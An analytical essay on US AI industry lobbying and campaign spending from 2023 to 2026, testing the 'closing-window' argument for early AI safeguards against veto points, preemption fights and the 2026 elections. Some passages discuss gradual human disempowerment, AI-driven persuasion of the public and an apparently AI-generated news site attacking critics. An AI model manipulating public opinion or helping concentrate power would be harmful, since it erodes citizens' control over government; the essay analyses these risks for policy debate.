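# AI industry political mobilization in the United States, 2023 to 2026, as a test of the closing-window argument

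## How AI rules are made and blocked in the United States

Artificial intelligence became a regular subject of American lawmaking in 2023, when Congress began to hold hearings on it after the release of ChatGPT. Since then, AI companies and their investors have hired lobbyists, joined trade groups and funded election campaigns to shape or prevent new rules. This mobilization is relevant to the closing-window argument, a claim in the debate over the dangers of advanced AI that safeguards must come early because those they would bind are gaining the power to block them. A safeguard here is a legal rule that limits what AI developers or AI systems may do, or that lets the public see and check what they do. How much power it takes to block a safeguard depends on how the American government makes laws, and a single legislative majority is seldom enough to pass one.

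In early December 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, and most existing AI rules came from the states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a Washington panel where a state legislator, a trade-group head and a privacy advocate disagreed about much but all doubted that Congress would pass such a law soon.

### Who takes part

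Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz hold stakes in many smaller AI companies and pursue their own political aims. Trade groups represent many firms. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, one such group, told the Washington panel that companies need a harmonized national approach because differing state definitions and duties burden small businesses most. Safety advocates, on the other side, are nonprofits that want rules to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control of AI. They often work with privacy, consumer and child-protection groups that have broader concerns.

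State legislators from both parties have written most of the AI rules now in force. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, wants developers to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew his bill in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it. Governors sign or veto the bills that state legislatures pass. In Congress, the House of Representatives has 435 members elected every two years, and the Senate has 100 members, two from each state, who serve six-year terms. The president can sign or veto federal bills and can also issue executive orders, which instruct federal agencies without a vote in Congress.

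### The path of a state bill

A veto point is a person or body whose refusal alone is enough to stop a law. In a typical state, the first is the committee the leadership sends a new bill to. Its chair decides when the bill gets a hearing, and its members can amend the bill or vote it down. A bill that costs money usually goes to a second committee on spending. The bill then needs a majority vote of the full chamber, after which it repeats the whole sequence in the other chamber (every state except Nebraska has two). Both chambers must agree on identical text.

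The governor is the last person who can block a state bill. Most state constitutions let the legislature override a veto by a two-thirds vote, but legislators seldom do, and California's have not done so in more than four decades. When one party controls both chambers, the governor can be a bill's biggest obstacle, because a governor is held responsible for the whole state's economy and may have national ambitions. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), governors vetoed or otherwise derailed several broad AI bills that they considered too burdensome for the industry, and legislators returned with narrower ones. State legislatures meet every year or two, so a defeat usually only delays a bill.

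### The path of a federal bill

The steps are the same in Washington, but the barriers are higher. Fox 5 DC's *What does it actually mean to flip Congress?* (2026) explains that in the House, the speaker uses the Rules Committee to decide which measures reach a vote, and committee chairs choose which bills get hearings. The speaker and the chairs all belong to the majority party. A bill that a House majority would support can therefore fail because the speaker never schedules a vote on it.

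In the Senate, the majority leader controls the schedule, but opponents can still keep a bill from a vote by prolonging debate, since Senate rules set no general limit on it. This tactic is called the filibuster. Senators can overcome it through cloture, a vote to end debate. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* describes the procedure. Sixteen senators file a motion, the Senate usually waits until the second day of session after that, and three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, must then vote for it. Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow. Opponents can force this process twice on most bills, once on the motion to take up the bill and again on the bill itself.

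In practice 41 senators can stop most laws, and they rarely need to make a speech to do it. A leader who expects a filibuster may never bring the bill to the floor, or the bill's supporters may accept changes they dislike to avoid one. Accepting such changes leads to dilution, in which a bill becomes law in a weaker form. The 60-vote requirement is a Senate rule, not part of the Constitution, so senators could change it, though formally ending debate on a rule change takes two-thirds of those present and voting.

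The president can veto a bill that both chambers pass, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each. Democrats won large majorities in November 2026, with 56 Senate seats and about 259 House seats, but not enough to invoke cloture or override a veto on their own. Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, calculated that they would need four Republican senators for cloture, and 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override President Trump. Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that a bill written to win four Republican senators might move so far from the Democratic starting point that a dozen or more would vote for it.

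### Why stopping a law is easier than passing one

Supporters of a bill have to get it through every veto point, while opponents need to block it at only one. As an illustration, a bill that must pass six veto points, with an independent 80 percent chance at each, has about a 26 percent chance of becoming law (0.8 to the sixth power). Real veto points are not independent, because a party that holds the House, the Senate and the presidency clears several of them together, and a disaster or scandal can change the odds at all of them at once. Supporters also face a deadline, since any bill that has not passed when a two-year Congress ends must start again.

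This advantage belongs to whoever prefers the current law, which is not always the industry. In a state with no AI law, a company that opposes safeguards only needs a bill to be stopped at one veto point. Once the state has enacted a safeguard, a company that wants to remove it must get a new state or federal law past every veto point. The closing-window argument relies partly on this asymmetry, because it would protect safeguards enacted early.

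### Reconciliation and must-pass bills

Congress has two ways to avoid part of the normal legislative process. One is budget reconciliation, a fast procedure for bills on taxes, spending and the debt limit. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) describes two phases. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that instructs named committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts. The committees then draft the changes, which Congress usually combines into one large bill. Senate debate on that bill stops after 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass it without a cloture vote. Of the 29 reconciliation bills Congress has considered since 1980, 24 became law, presidents vetoed four, and one failed in the Senate.

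Under the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, any senator may object to material in a reconciliation bill that is extraneous to the budget. Two of the rule's six tests matter most for AI policy. A provision is extraneous if it changes neither spending nor revenue, or if its budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, reviews drafts before the debate. If an objection succeeds, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill goes ahead, unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule. This is why senators wrote their version of the 2025 moratorium, a ban on enforcing state AI laws for a fixed number of years, as a condition on federal broadband money.

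Reconciliation also gives opponents a chance to get a separate vote on a provision that its sponsors have tucked into a thousand-page bill, which puts every senator on record about it. After the 20 hours of debate expire, senators can keep offering amendments and voting on them one after another, with almost no further debate, in a session that staff call a "vote-arama".

Must-pass bills are ones Congress cannot let fail without serious disruption, chiefly the annual spending bills and the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy each year. They still need 60 votes in the Senate, but few members want to be blamed for a closed government or a missing defense bill, so party leaders attach measures that might never pass alone. In November 2026, members of both parties were trying to use the defense bill to tighten controls on exports of AI chips to China, with support from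 the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Either side of an AI dispute can use must-pass bills this way, but the leaders who negotiate the final text can leave out a contested provision.

### Preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, distinguish two main forms. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation states that it overrides state rules. In implied preemption, courts infer this from a law's structure and purpose when federal regulation fills the whole field, nobody could comply with both sets of rules, or the state rule obstructs Congress's goals. Supporters of preemption point to uniform national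 rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can experiment, state government is closer to voters, and state courts compensate people whom federal regulators have failed to protect.

Congress can override every state rule on a subject or only those weaker than the federal standard, a choice central to the AI bills of 2025 and 2026. Either kind of override requires a federal law. Without one, a president can order government lawyers to sue states or can threaten to withhold grants, as Trump did in December 2025, but an executive order does not by itself cancel a state law.

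### How money enters

Lobbying means making a case directly to legislators and officials, usually through paid professionals. It is the everyday form of influence, and much of it concerns the wording of bills the public never hears about. Federal law requires lobbyists to register and report their income or spending each quarter, and states have their own rules.

A corporation may not give its own money to a federal candidate, but it may set up a traditional political action committee (PAC), which collects capped voluntary donations and can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not give to them or coordinate its spending with them. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces super PACs to two 2010 court decisions, *Citizens United*, which allowed corporations and unions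 to spend independently on elections, and *SpeechNow*, which struck down limits on contributions to groups that only spend independently. The Federal Election Commission's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists the donors who are still barred, including foreign nationals and federal contractors. The ban covers AI firms that are federal contractors, although their executives may still give their own money.

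Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that does not name its own. According to USAFacts' *Dark money definition*, social welfare organizations, labor unions and trade associations can all pay for political advertising without naming their donors. In *“Gray Money” Is Fueling a Bipartisan Arms Race for Control of Congress*, Shaw (2026) counted at least $642 million that such nonprofits had passed to super PACs and similar committees by late August 2026, or 14 percent of the large contributions he examined. He considered the total almost certainly too low because he counted only groups whose status he could confirm. A bill to require more disclosure passed the House in 2010 but fell one vote short of the 60 it needed in the Senate.

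The money has the most effect where few people vote. Parties choose their candidates in primary elections, and in a district that leans heavily to one party, the winner of that party's primary almost always takes the seat. Cerrone's *Primary Voters Elect Most of Congress. They're Not Like Most Americans* (2026) estimated that 7 percent of voters decided 87 percent of the 2024 congressional races in this way. Cerrone's organization, Unite America, campaigns to open primaries to all voters, but independent analysts describe a similar pattern. The Cook Political Report, an election forecaster, rated only 18 of 435 House races as toss-ups in February 2026, according to NPR's *Only a fraction of House seats are competitive* (2026). Democrats gained 44 House seats in November, more than that forecast suggested, including some in districts that Republicans had held comfortably, according to Outlook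 India's *A Third Impeachment?* (2026). But about nine in ten seats stayed with the same party, so for most members the more likely threat is a challenger from their own party. Michigan Public's *How single-party primary elections are reshaping Congress* (2026) reported that primary voters in Indiana, Kentucky and Louisiana removed Republican officeholders who had defied Trump that spring.

### Timeline, 2023 to January 2027

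- May 16, 2023: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licenses for powerful AI models at a Senate hearing.
- July 21, 2023: Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- October 30, 2023: President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report safety tests.
- September 29, 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier developers.
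- January 20, 2025: Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term.
- May 22, 2025: The House passed a reconciliation bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium.
- August 2025: Investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC network with over $100 million in pledges.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law on transparency and safety for frontier developers.
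- December 11, 2025: Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers.
- June 2026: An Illinois bill that added independent audits awaited the governor's signature.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats won both chambers of Congress, as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported that day.
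- November 2026: Representative Lori Trahan was redrafting a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, to displace only weaker state AI laws.
- January 3, 2027: The new Congress is due to convene.

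## The closing-window argument, premise by premise

Because enacted laws are hard to remove, supporters of the closing-window argument want legislators to pass safeguards while AI companies are still politically weak. Authors who make this case stress different parts of it, but it has four premises:

1. Growth: AI's success gives the people who control it more political resources.
2. Blocking: they use these resources to stop safeguards that would bind them.
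3. Outpacing: their power to block grows faster than opposing pressure, which is the combined push for safeguards from voters, incidents, rival donors, employees and state officials.
4. Persistence: leverage is hard to regain once lost. Leverage here is the strictest safeguard that its backers could get into law and keep there with a given effort.

The conclusion is that legislators should enact safeguards early, even while they are unsure how serious the risks are and which rules would work best.

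Growth and Blocking are true of most large industries. Banks and drug companies have money and use it against rules they dislike, yet the United States regulates both heavily. These two premises imply only that resistance will increase. Leverage falls only if Outpacing is also true, since resistance could double while public pressure tripled. The argument also needs Persistence, because if leverage returned every few years, legislators could wait for it and accept whatever harm occurred in the meantime.

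The power in question may be ordinary money and lobbying, which any rich industry has, or AI-derived power, which comes from using AI or from other people's dependence on it. A company has AI-derived power if, for example, it can sway voters with its own models, or if a government cannot run its offices without them. There are many historical cases of rich industries resisting regulation but hardly any of AI-derived power, so what happened with railroads or tobacco is a limited guide.

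### Growth

*Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes a race between policymakers who are learning about a new technology and an industry that is becoming an interest group. Regulators can impose the best rule for a familiar technology before the industry becomes strong, but nobody yet knows the best rule for a new one. Policymakers learn mostly by watching the technology in use, so they learn faster when the industry grows faster. But growth also adds to the industry's political power, so by the time policymakers know which rule they want, they may no longer be able to pass it.

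Earlier economists asked whether a policymaker can learn about harms before they occur. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argued that if laboratory tests could reveal the harms, regulators should hold the industry back until they have the results. Joshua Gans worked out when it is better to let the industry grow, or even to speed it up, to learn about the harms sooner. Callander, who teaches at Stanford's business school, adds that the policymaker's power to act on what she learns shrinks as the industry grows, so by the fifth year she may be unable to reverse a decision that she could have reversed in the first.

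His account of political power starts from votes. Elected officials can ignore people whose vote does not depend on an issue, however many of them there are, and they respond to groups that can deliver votes directly or indirectly. Callander follows the economist Mancur Olson in advising anyone who wants to predict a political outcome to weigh the interest groups on each side and pay less attention to opinion polls. A group's weight depends on four things:

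- Numbers: how many voters work in the industry or in the firms that supply and depend on it.
- Message: how much sympathy the public has for the group.
- Money: what it can spend on campaigns and lobbying.
- Coverage: whether its voters live where the electoral rules make their votes count.

The main objection to Growth is that market success does not bring money, numbers, coverage and message in equal measure. A company that earns enormous sums with a few thousand employees in one city has money but small numbers and little geographic coverage. If the public also dislikes it, its message is a handicap. Callander accepts this, writing that an industry's political power correlates with its market power but is not proportional to it. His proposed remedies depend on keeping the two separate.

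Money alone can still achieve a good deal. Callander points to the cryptocurrency industry, which has few workers but used the high market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor of the 2024 US elections. Dependence on AI is another resource, which his list omits. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that as AI enters the economy, the military and daily life, the immediate drawbacks of restraining it become more visible, and that investors are already building data centers on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI.

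David Sacks has already used the economy's dependence on AI as an argument against restraint. In November 2025, when he was the White House adviser on AI, he said that AI investment accounted for half of US economic growth and that reversing course would risk a recession. Casey Mock, a former Amazon lobbyist who teaches technology policy at Duke University, reported the remark that month in his essay *Silicon Valley Found a Cure for Accountability. It Takes Six Months*, which the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) republished. An industry whose decline could plausibly cause a recession has influence even over officials who take none of its money.

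### Blocking

AI companies need a motive to block restraint as well as the means. Barnett thinks they have one because they choose leaders who tend to believe strongly in the benefits of advanced AI and expect great personal rewards from building it. He expects them to lobby against restraint as they already lobby against milder rules. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, observe that the prospect of future profits is already enough to make companies oppose some kinds of regulation. They cite the tobacco industry as a precedent because it spent decades using its wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes.

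Mock recalls that his surest way to block a bill at Amazon was to slow it down until the legislature ran out of time. State legislatures have short sessions and small staffs, and they must pass a budget before they go home. He read the draft executive order of November 2025, which threatened to sue states and withhold federal money from them, as the same tactic on a larger scale. Even if the courts eventually struck the order down, the threat might persuade legislators to drop their AI bills for a session, and by the next one AI products would be harder to restrict.

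AI may also give companies new ways to influence the public. Barnett cites research on the persuasive power of language models and expects companies to use their own systems to win public support for continued development. He knows of one documented case, in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that focused on discrediting critics. One site is thin evidence for the general claim, and he does not try to show that the site changed any vote.

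Blocking is weak as a general claim because an industry seldom has a single interest. A developer that already tests its models carefully may welcome a law that makes its rivals do the same. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* discusses a draft safety bill that Anthropic gave lawmakers in 2026. Callander suggests encouraging such splits by regulating the structure of the industry, so that the firms with the most money are separate from the firms with many employees and a sympathetic public image. Companies that competed politically could not overwhelm the legislature together, and each would have a reason to reveal what it knew about the technology when lobbying against the others.

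A split does not always help the public, though. Callander himself warns that the first companies in a market are also the first in politics, and that they may lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach and keep newer rivals out. Half the industry may then support a law because it protects them from competition. He also cites his earlier finding with Hongyi Li that regulators have more trouble getting information about harms from firms in more competitive markets. Political rivalry would have to overcome that tendency.

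One company may defeat a bill that five others support by persuading a single committee chair or governor. A divided industry therefore weakens Blocking mainly when the bill's supporters put comparable effort into influencing the same legislators. A public statement of support takes little effort, and it does not protect a senator from an opponent with a large advertising budget.

### Outpacing

Callander offers one reason to expect the industry to win the race. He argues that the policymaker's control erodes "endogenously", meaning that the industry's growth is enough to cause the loss, without a scandal or a change of government. Growth adds to the industry's resources every year, but nothing comparable strengthens scattered voters, most of whom will never choose a candidate because of AI. But his chapter is a few pages long, with no formal model or data on AI companies, and he describes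 part of it as speculation. He also regards the problem as hard but not intractable.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what societies should do before AI begins to speed up research dramatically, gives a second reason. While nobody knows who will gain power from AI, almost everyone can agree that no small group should be able to seize control of the government. Once the likely winners know who they are, they have a reason to defend their position, and agreement becomes much harder. The paper applies the same logic to countries. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it, but whichever had already won would have no reason to share.

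This mechanism depends on uncertainty and would operate even if no company spent money on politics. It concerns extreme concentrations of power, so it applies to ordinary safeguards only by analogy. A startup that might one day train the most capable models has less reason to fight a rule on such models than the few companies that already train them. But uncertainty can also give a startup more reason to fight the rule, since one that will never reach the frontier has no reason to fight it.

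Kulveit and colleagues argue that opposing pressure could weaken in the longer term. People influence the state deliberately, through elections and protest, and also without trying, because the state needs their work and cooperation. Most governments rely on taxes that depend on their citizens' productivity, which gives them a reason to keep people educated and healthy. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and officials can use discretion in applying rules. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence was a main reason states became more responsive to their populations.

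AI could remove these connections one at a time. If AI systems did most of the work, tax revenue would come mainly from the profits of the companies that ran them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and have less need to listen to their citizens. If machines also did much of the policing and administration, fewer people could refuse an order, and the state could detect and stop protests earlier. Elections might continue but give citizens less and less power. Companies could meanwhile use their growing wealth to shape policy in ways that made them wealthier still.

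On this account, Outpacing could come true even if the AI industry's own lobbying never increased, because the public would become less able to answer it. This mechanism is mostly a prediction, since the same paper puts labor's share of US output at around 60 percent, a level that has been remarkably stable for over a century. We therefore can't learn much from American politics between 2023 and 2026 about whether the prediction is right, but we can learn whether public pressure was growing or shrinking relative to the industry while citizens still had their old importance.

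A backlash could counter all this. Visible power tends to create enemies, and Barnett allows that job losses and malicious uses of AI could counteract public support for the technology. Anton Leicht, who studies AI politics at the Carnegie Endowment, told Schneider in *How AI becomes a political crisis* that a few local waves of layoffs would be enough to make AI unemployment a major issue, since politicians in both parties would gain by drawing attention to them. This roughly fits Callander's framework, since an industry that angers the public loses on message while it gains on money, and the net effect could be positive or negative. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that in one exit poll after the November 2026 elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

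Defenders of Outpacing can reply that public anger is often brief and may not be about the risk a safeguard addresses. Crowell & Moring report that voters in the same elections approved over 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. A limit on data centers may slow a company down, but it does not make the company test its models or disclose an accident. Public anger also has to last through committee hearings, floor votes and a possible veto, while companies keep their lobbyists on the payroll even in quiet years. Still, a law passed during a backlash can stay in force after the anger fades.

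Which side grows faster depends on what laws legislators could pass and keep in successive years. Theory cannot settle this, and neither the industry's spending nor opinion polling is enough by itself to measure it.

### Persistence

The case for Persistence predates the current wave of lobbying. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021), published more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, proposed standards requiring AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a contemporary system should have recognized as too likely to be false. It gave several reasons for starting at once. There was little precedent to constrain the discussion. Few powerful actors yet had a stake in the rules for AI speech, so lawmakers could act without substantial resistance, though the paper considered this unlikely to last. Early standards might also shape later ones, with a core that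 could survive for decades, much as a constitution does.

The prediction about resistance has held up, since AI companies and their investors now lobby and spend on elections. The claim that early standards last is harder to check. Evans and colleagues rely on general research into how laws and institutions resist change, none of it about AI. If rules are hard to change, a bad early law or a long habit of having no law will last, just as a good early law will.

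Barnett gives a more direct assessment. He lists 15 ways governments might lose the option to restrain AI development if they later wanted to, and rates each by how hard it would be to undo.

| Rating | Ways of losing the option to restrain AI |
|---|---|
| Reversible | AI company influence; refusal by states to accept international verification; weak deterrence and enforcement; evasion of chip monitoring |
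| Difficult | Societal dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes; existing AI chips that governments cannot track; new chip production that they cannot track; training spread over many small sites; failed restrictions on research |
| Almost impossible | Continued progress in algorithms; new AI methods and gains from running models longer; development of catastrophically dangerous models; release of such models; release of models that can operate without people |

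Barnett puts company influence in the reversible group, even though he expects the companies to grow more powerful. He does not defend the rating at length, but it is awkward for the closing-window argument, because he too believes governments should act soon and yet treats lobbying power as something they can take back. His urgency comes mainly from the other two rows. However, societal dependence is also political, and he considers it hard to undo.

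The best-known objection to Persistence is historical. In the late nineteenth century, American railroads and oil trusts could buy legislatures and intimidate judges. Mock, who otherwise warns that time is running out, describes how that power declined. State attorneys general in Texas and Ohio took Standard Oil to court before President Theodore Roosevelt made his name as a trust-buster. Midwestern legislatures passed railroad rate laws, which the Supreme Court later upheld, and Congress followed the states. These companies had more control over government than AI companies have today, and they lost much of it. The federal structure that had slowed reform also let reformers begin in the states.

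Mock's own deadline also looks wrong now. He wrote that states had roughly until the end of their 2026 sessions to act, after which the midterm campaign would consume political attention. Anyone who concluded in June 2026 that the chance was gone would have been wrong by November, when Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, Democratic proposals generally treat federal AI rules as a minimum that states may exceed, and congressional preemption of state laws has become far less likely.

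A defender of Persistence can answer that the railroads never had power derived from AI. They could overcharge farmers, but they could not replace them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence, such as special taxes or requirements for human oversight, to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to get around a limit grows with the economic value it gives up, and countries that adopt strict limits may fall behind those that do not. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

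The reply is persuasive as a warning, but it shifts to a different version of the premise. For ordinary money and lobbying, both the history and Barnett's rating suggest that lost leverage can return. The premise may be true for AI-derived power, but there is no historical case to test it against.

### Early rules may be wrong

Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because a law passed in ignorance may do harm. Callander's race exists only because nobody yet knows the right rules. Legislators who act early do so without the knowledge that waiting would bring, and by the Persistence premise their mistakes will be hard to correct.

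Evans and colleagues describe several ways their own proposal could go wrong. An official body that judged what counts as true could fall under political control, and later judgments might copy its early errors. Compliance could become so expensive that it slowed useful research, while established companies lobbied to keep the rules because they kept competitors out. Rules that cost a lot to follow and little to evade would also hurt honest firms most.

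The Cato Institute worries instead that a safety law letting officials shut down a dangerous model might also let them shut down one whose answers they dislike. Its analysts want a clear threshold for action and judicial review of each decision. Anthropic's draft, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. That kind of threshold is easier to enforce fairly than a general power to act against unsafe AI, though a regulator would still have to judge a risk before anyone was hurt.

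Supporters of early action have partial answers. Evans and colleagues point out that some rules will appear anyway, perhaps in a hurried response to a scandal, so careful early work makes bad rules less likely. They also suggest basing standards on evidence instead of precedent, so that institutions can revise them.

Callander proposes deciding early who will make the rules and leaving their content for later. Congress could give authority over AI to an independent agency. Opponents could then take that authority away only by passing a new law, which would have to clear the Senate's 60-vote threshold. He asks how different the finance industry might look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the misconduct of the 2000s. The industry may come to control such an agency, though he thinks a new one devoted to AI would be less vulnerable to this than an existing one. The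 60-vote threshold would offer less protection against a president who appointed hostile leaders to the agency.

Barnett recommends inexpensive ways for the government to learn more about AI. Developers would have to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips, and employees who disclosed problems would have legal protection. In Callander's race, these rules speed up the policymaker's learning without slowing the industry much. They are also the least risky to adopt in ignorance, since a pointless reporting duty creates some needless paperwork, whereas a misplaced ban could stop valuable research. The closing-window argument is therefore stronger for transparency rules than for strict limits on what companies may build.

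### Acting now or waiting

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. Suppose that a safeguard's strength runs from 0 (no protection) to 1 (everything its backers want). If the backers act now, they have a 0.5 chance of passing a law, but its strength is only 0.4 because they know little about the technology. If they wait five years, they will know enough to write a law with a strength of 0.8. The expected strength of each choice is the chance of passage multiplied by the law's strength.

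| Choice | Chance of passage | Strength if passed | Expected strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Wait, and the industry's power outpaces public pressure | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Wait, and a backlash raises the chance of passage | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

In the second row the chance of passage falls to 0.2, and acting now is better, by 0.20 to 0.16. In the third row a backlash keeps the chance at 0.4, and waiting is much better, at 0.32. Growth and Blocking may hold in both cases, since even with the backlash the industry has made passage less likely than it is today. The cases differ in how far the chance falls, which is the subject of Outpacing.

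Waiting breaks even if the later chance of passage is 0.25, because 0.25 times 0.8 equals the 0.20 expected from acting now. Waiting is better when the strength of the law grows by a larger factor than the chance of passage shrinks. Here the strength doubles, so acting now is better only if the chance falls by more than half. A modest decline in leverage therefore doesn't justify haste if legislators have a great deal to learn, but a steep enough decline does.

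The table treats the two choices as exclusive, but backers who fail now can usually try again. If a first attempt has a 0.5 chance of failing and a second has a 0.2 chance of succeeding, the expected strength of trying now and again later is 0.20 plus 0.5 times 0.16, or 0.28. With the backlash it is 0.20 plus 0.5 times 0.32, or 0.36, slightly better than the 0.32 from waiting alone. Under these assumptions, waiting is better only if the later chance of success exceeds 0.5. The calculation assumes that an early failure does no damage. In practice, a defeat may help backers build a coalition for the next bill, or it may use up goodwill and give opponents time to organize.

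If an early law also has only a 75 percent chance of lasting, for example because Congress might override a state law, the expected strength of acting now drops from 0.20 to 0.15, just below that of waiting with Outpacing. But the table leaves out the protection an early law gives people during the five years of waiting. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the exercise helps identify which disagreements matter. Two people who agree that the industry will grow stronger, and even that it will usually oppose safeguards, can still choose opposite strategies because they expect different things from the public.

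### Technical closure

Much of the literature on closing windows concerns physical and technical changes that would defeat a safeguard even if every legislator supported it. Barnett, who focuses mainly on these changes, considers a regime in which governments would ban AI training runs above a certain amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centers, and verify one another's compliance. Such a regime is feasible now because a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and most of the computing power sits in a limited number of large data centers.

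Several trends could undermine it. Smuggling and ordinary sales spread chips to places that governments cannot inspect. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to the estimates he cites. Eventually a dangerous model might need so little computing power that its training would go unnoticed. Methods for spreading a training run over many small sites would also make training harder to detect.

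A dangerous model would be hard to eliminate once trained. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, but a few can run it. The files for the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and training leaves many copies on different machines. A company could delete its model in good faith and still be unable to prove to a rival government that no copy remained. Barnett also thinks nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he recommends acting before clear warning signs appear.

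This argument reaches the same conclusion as the closing-window argument but would hold even if AI companies had no lobbyists. The two arguments also apply to different rules. Barnett says his monitoring measures are less useful for governments that accept lower levels of assurance, such as those relying on legal liability or company reports. A state can still require a developer to publish its safety tests no matter how many chips have crossed a border. But technical closure would limit what a future Congress could achieve even if the public had won every political battle by then, because it might be too late to control a model already in circulation.

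### The policy window

Political journalists and strategists also use "window" to mean a policy window, a short period in which events and politics make a law passable. A policy window can reopen after it closes. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in September that the time for Congress to act on AI before the midterms had essentially run out. That deadline came from the legislative calendar, which starts over with a new Congress.

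Early in 2026, Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, predicted deadlock until the midterms, because Democrats in Congress could probably get the same law on better terms in the next Congress and could campaign against the technology industry until then. He expected a brief window to open soon after the new members took their seats, because fewer legislators would be content to do nothing and the administration would find it awkward to veto a rare bipartisan agreement. Presidential primaries would close it from around late 2027, since candidates who want to campaign on an issue have a reason not to settle it beforehand.

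The forecast bears on Outpacing because the Democrats who preferred to wait were betting that their leverage would rise, and the election made that bet look sound. Leicht was less accurate about the campaign. He expected general political noise to drown out most of the signal about AI, but the exit poll suggests that many voters had AI in mind. Still, a single poll that combined AI with data centers cannot show how many votes the subject changed.

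Leicht also thought the pressure to do something during a window might lead to a poor bargain, such as broad preemption of state laws in exchange for narrow rules about whichever harm was in the news. He advised safety advocates to connect their proposals to problems that voters already cared about. For example, a child-safety bill could require tests for deceptive and flattering behavior in chatbots, and those tests would also be useful for more advanced systems.

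Recurring windows would weaken Persistence but not refute it, because leverage could still be shrinking while legislators keep passing bills. One successful session isn't enough to tell whether leverage is shrinking or just rising and falling with events. That depends on whether each window allows laws as strict as the one before.

In December 2026 the window Leicht predicted had not yet opened. The National Law Review expects hearings and demands for company documents in early 2027, but says vetoes, the filibuster and disagreements among Democrats may keep many proposals from becoming law before the 2028 elections. The Cato Institute welcomes the prospect of a veto and hopes it will leave room only for narrow bills. If Leicht's timetable is right, Congress will have less than a year to pass anything before the presidential candidates begin to compete over the issue.

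## Leverage and what would show it shrinking

The closing-window argument concerns how leverage changes over the years, so it might still be right even if Congress passed an AI safety law in 2027. Leverage here means the strictest safeguard that backers could get enacted and kept with a given effort, so measuring it requires a scale of strictness. A rough scale, from least to most strict, is a duty to publish documents, to report incidents to a regulator, to admit outside auditors, to meet a set standard or pay a penalty, and to get the government's permission before releasing a model. Scope and penalties matter too, since a demanding standard that covers two companies and carries a trivial fine may restrain the industry less than a modest one that covers every company.

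A law that Congress overrides a year later does not count as "kept." Leverage also depends on the effort required. If backers need three times the money and staff to pass the same law they passed two years ago, their leverage has fallen, even though they won both times. Nobody can observe what backers "could" have got, because a legislature votes only on the bills in front of it, so anyone measuring leverage has to infer it from imperfect signs.

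### Money, victories and polls

The industry's spending is much easier to observe than leverage, since lobbyists report it every quarter. But companies spend more when they feel threatened, so a jump in lobbying can mean that leverage over them is rising. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a study of 98 disputes in Washington, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) concluded that groups decide how much to put into a fight based on their chance of success and what their rivals are doing.

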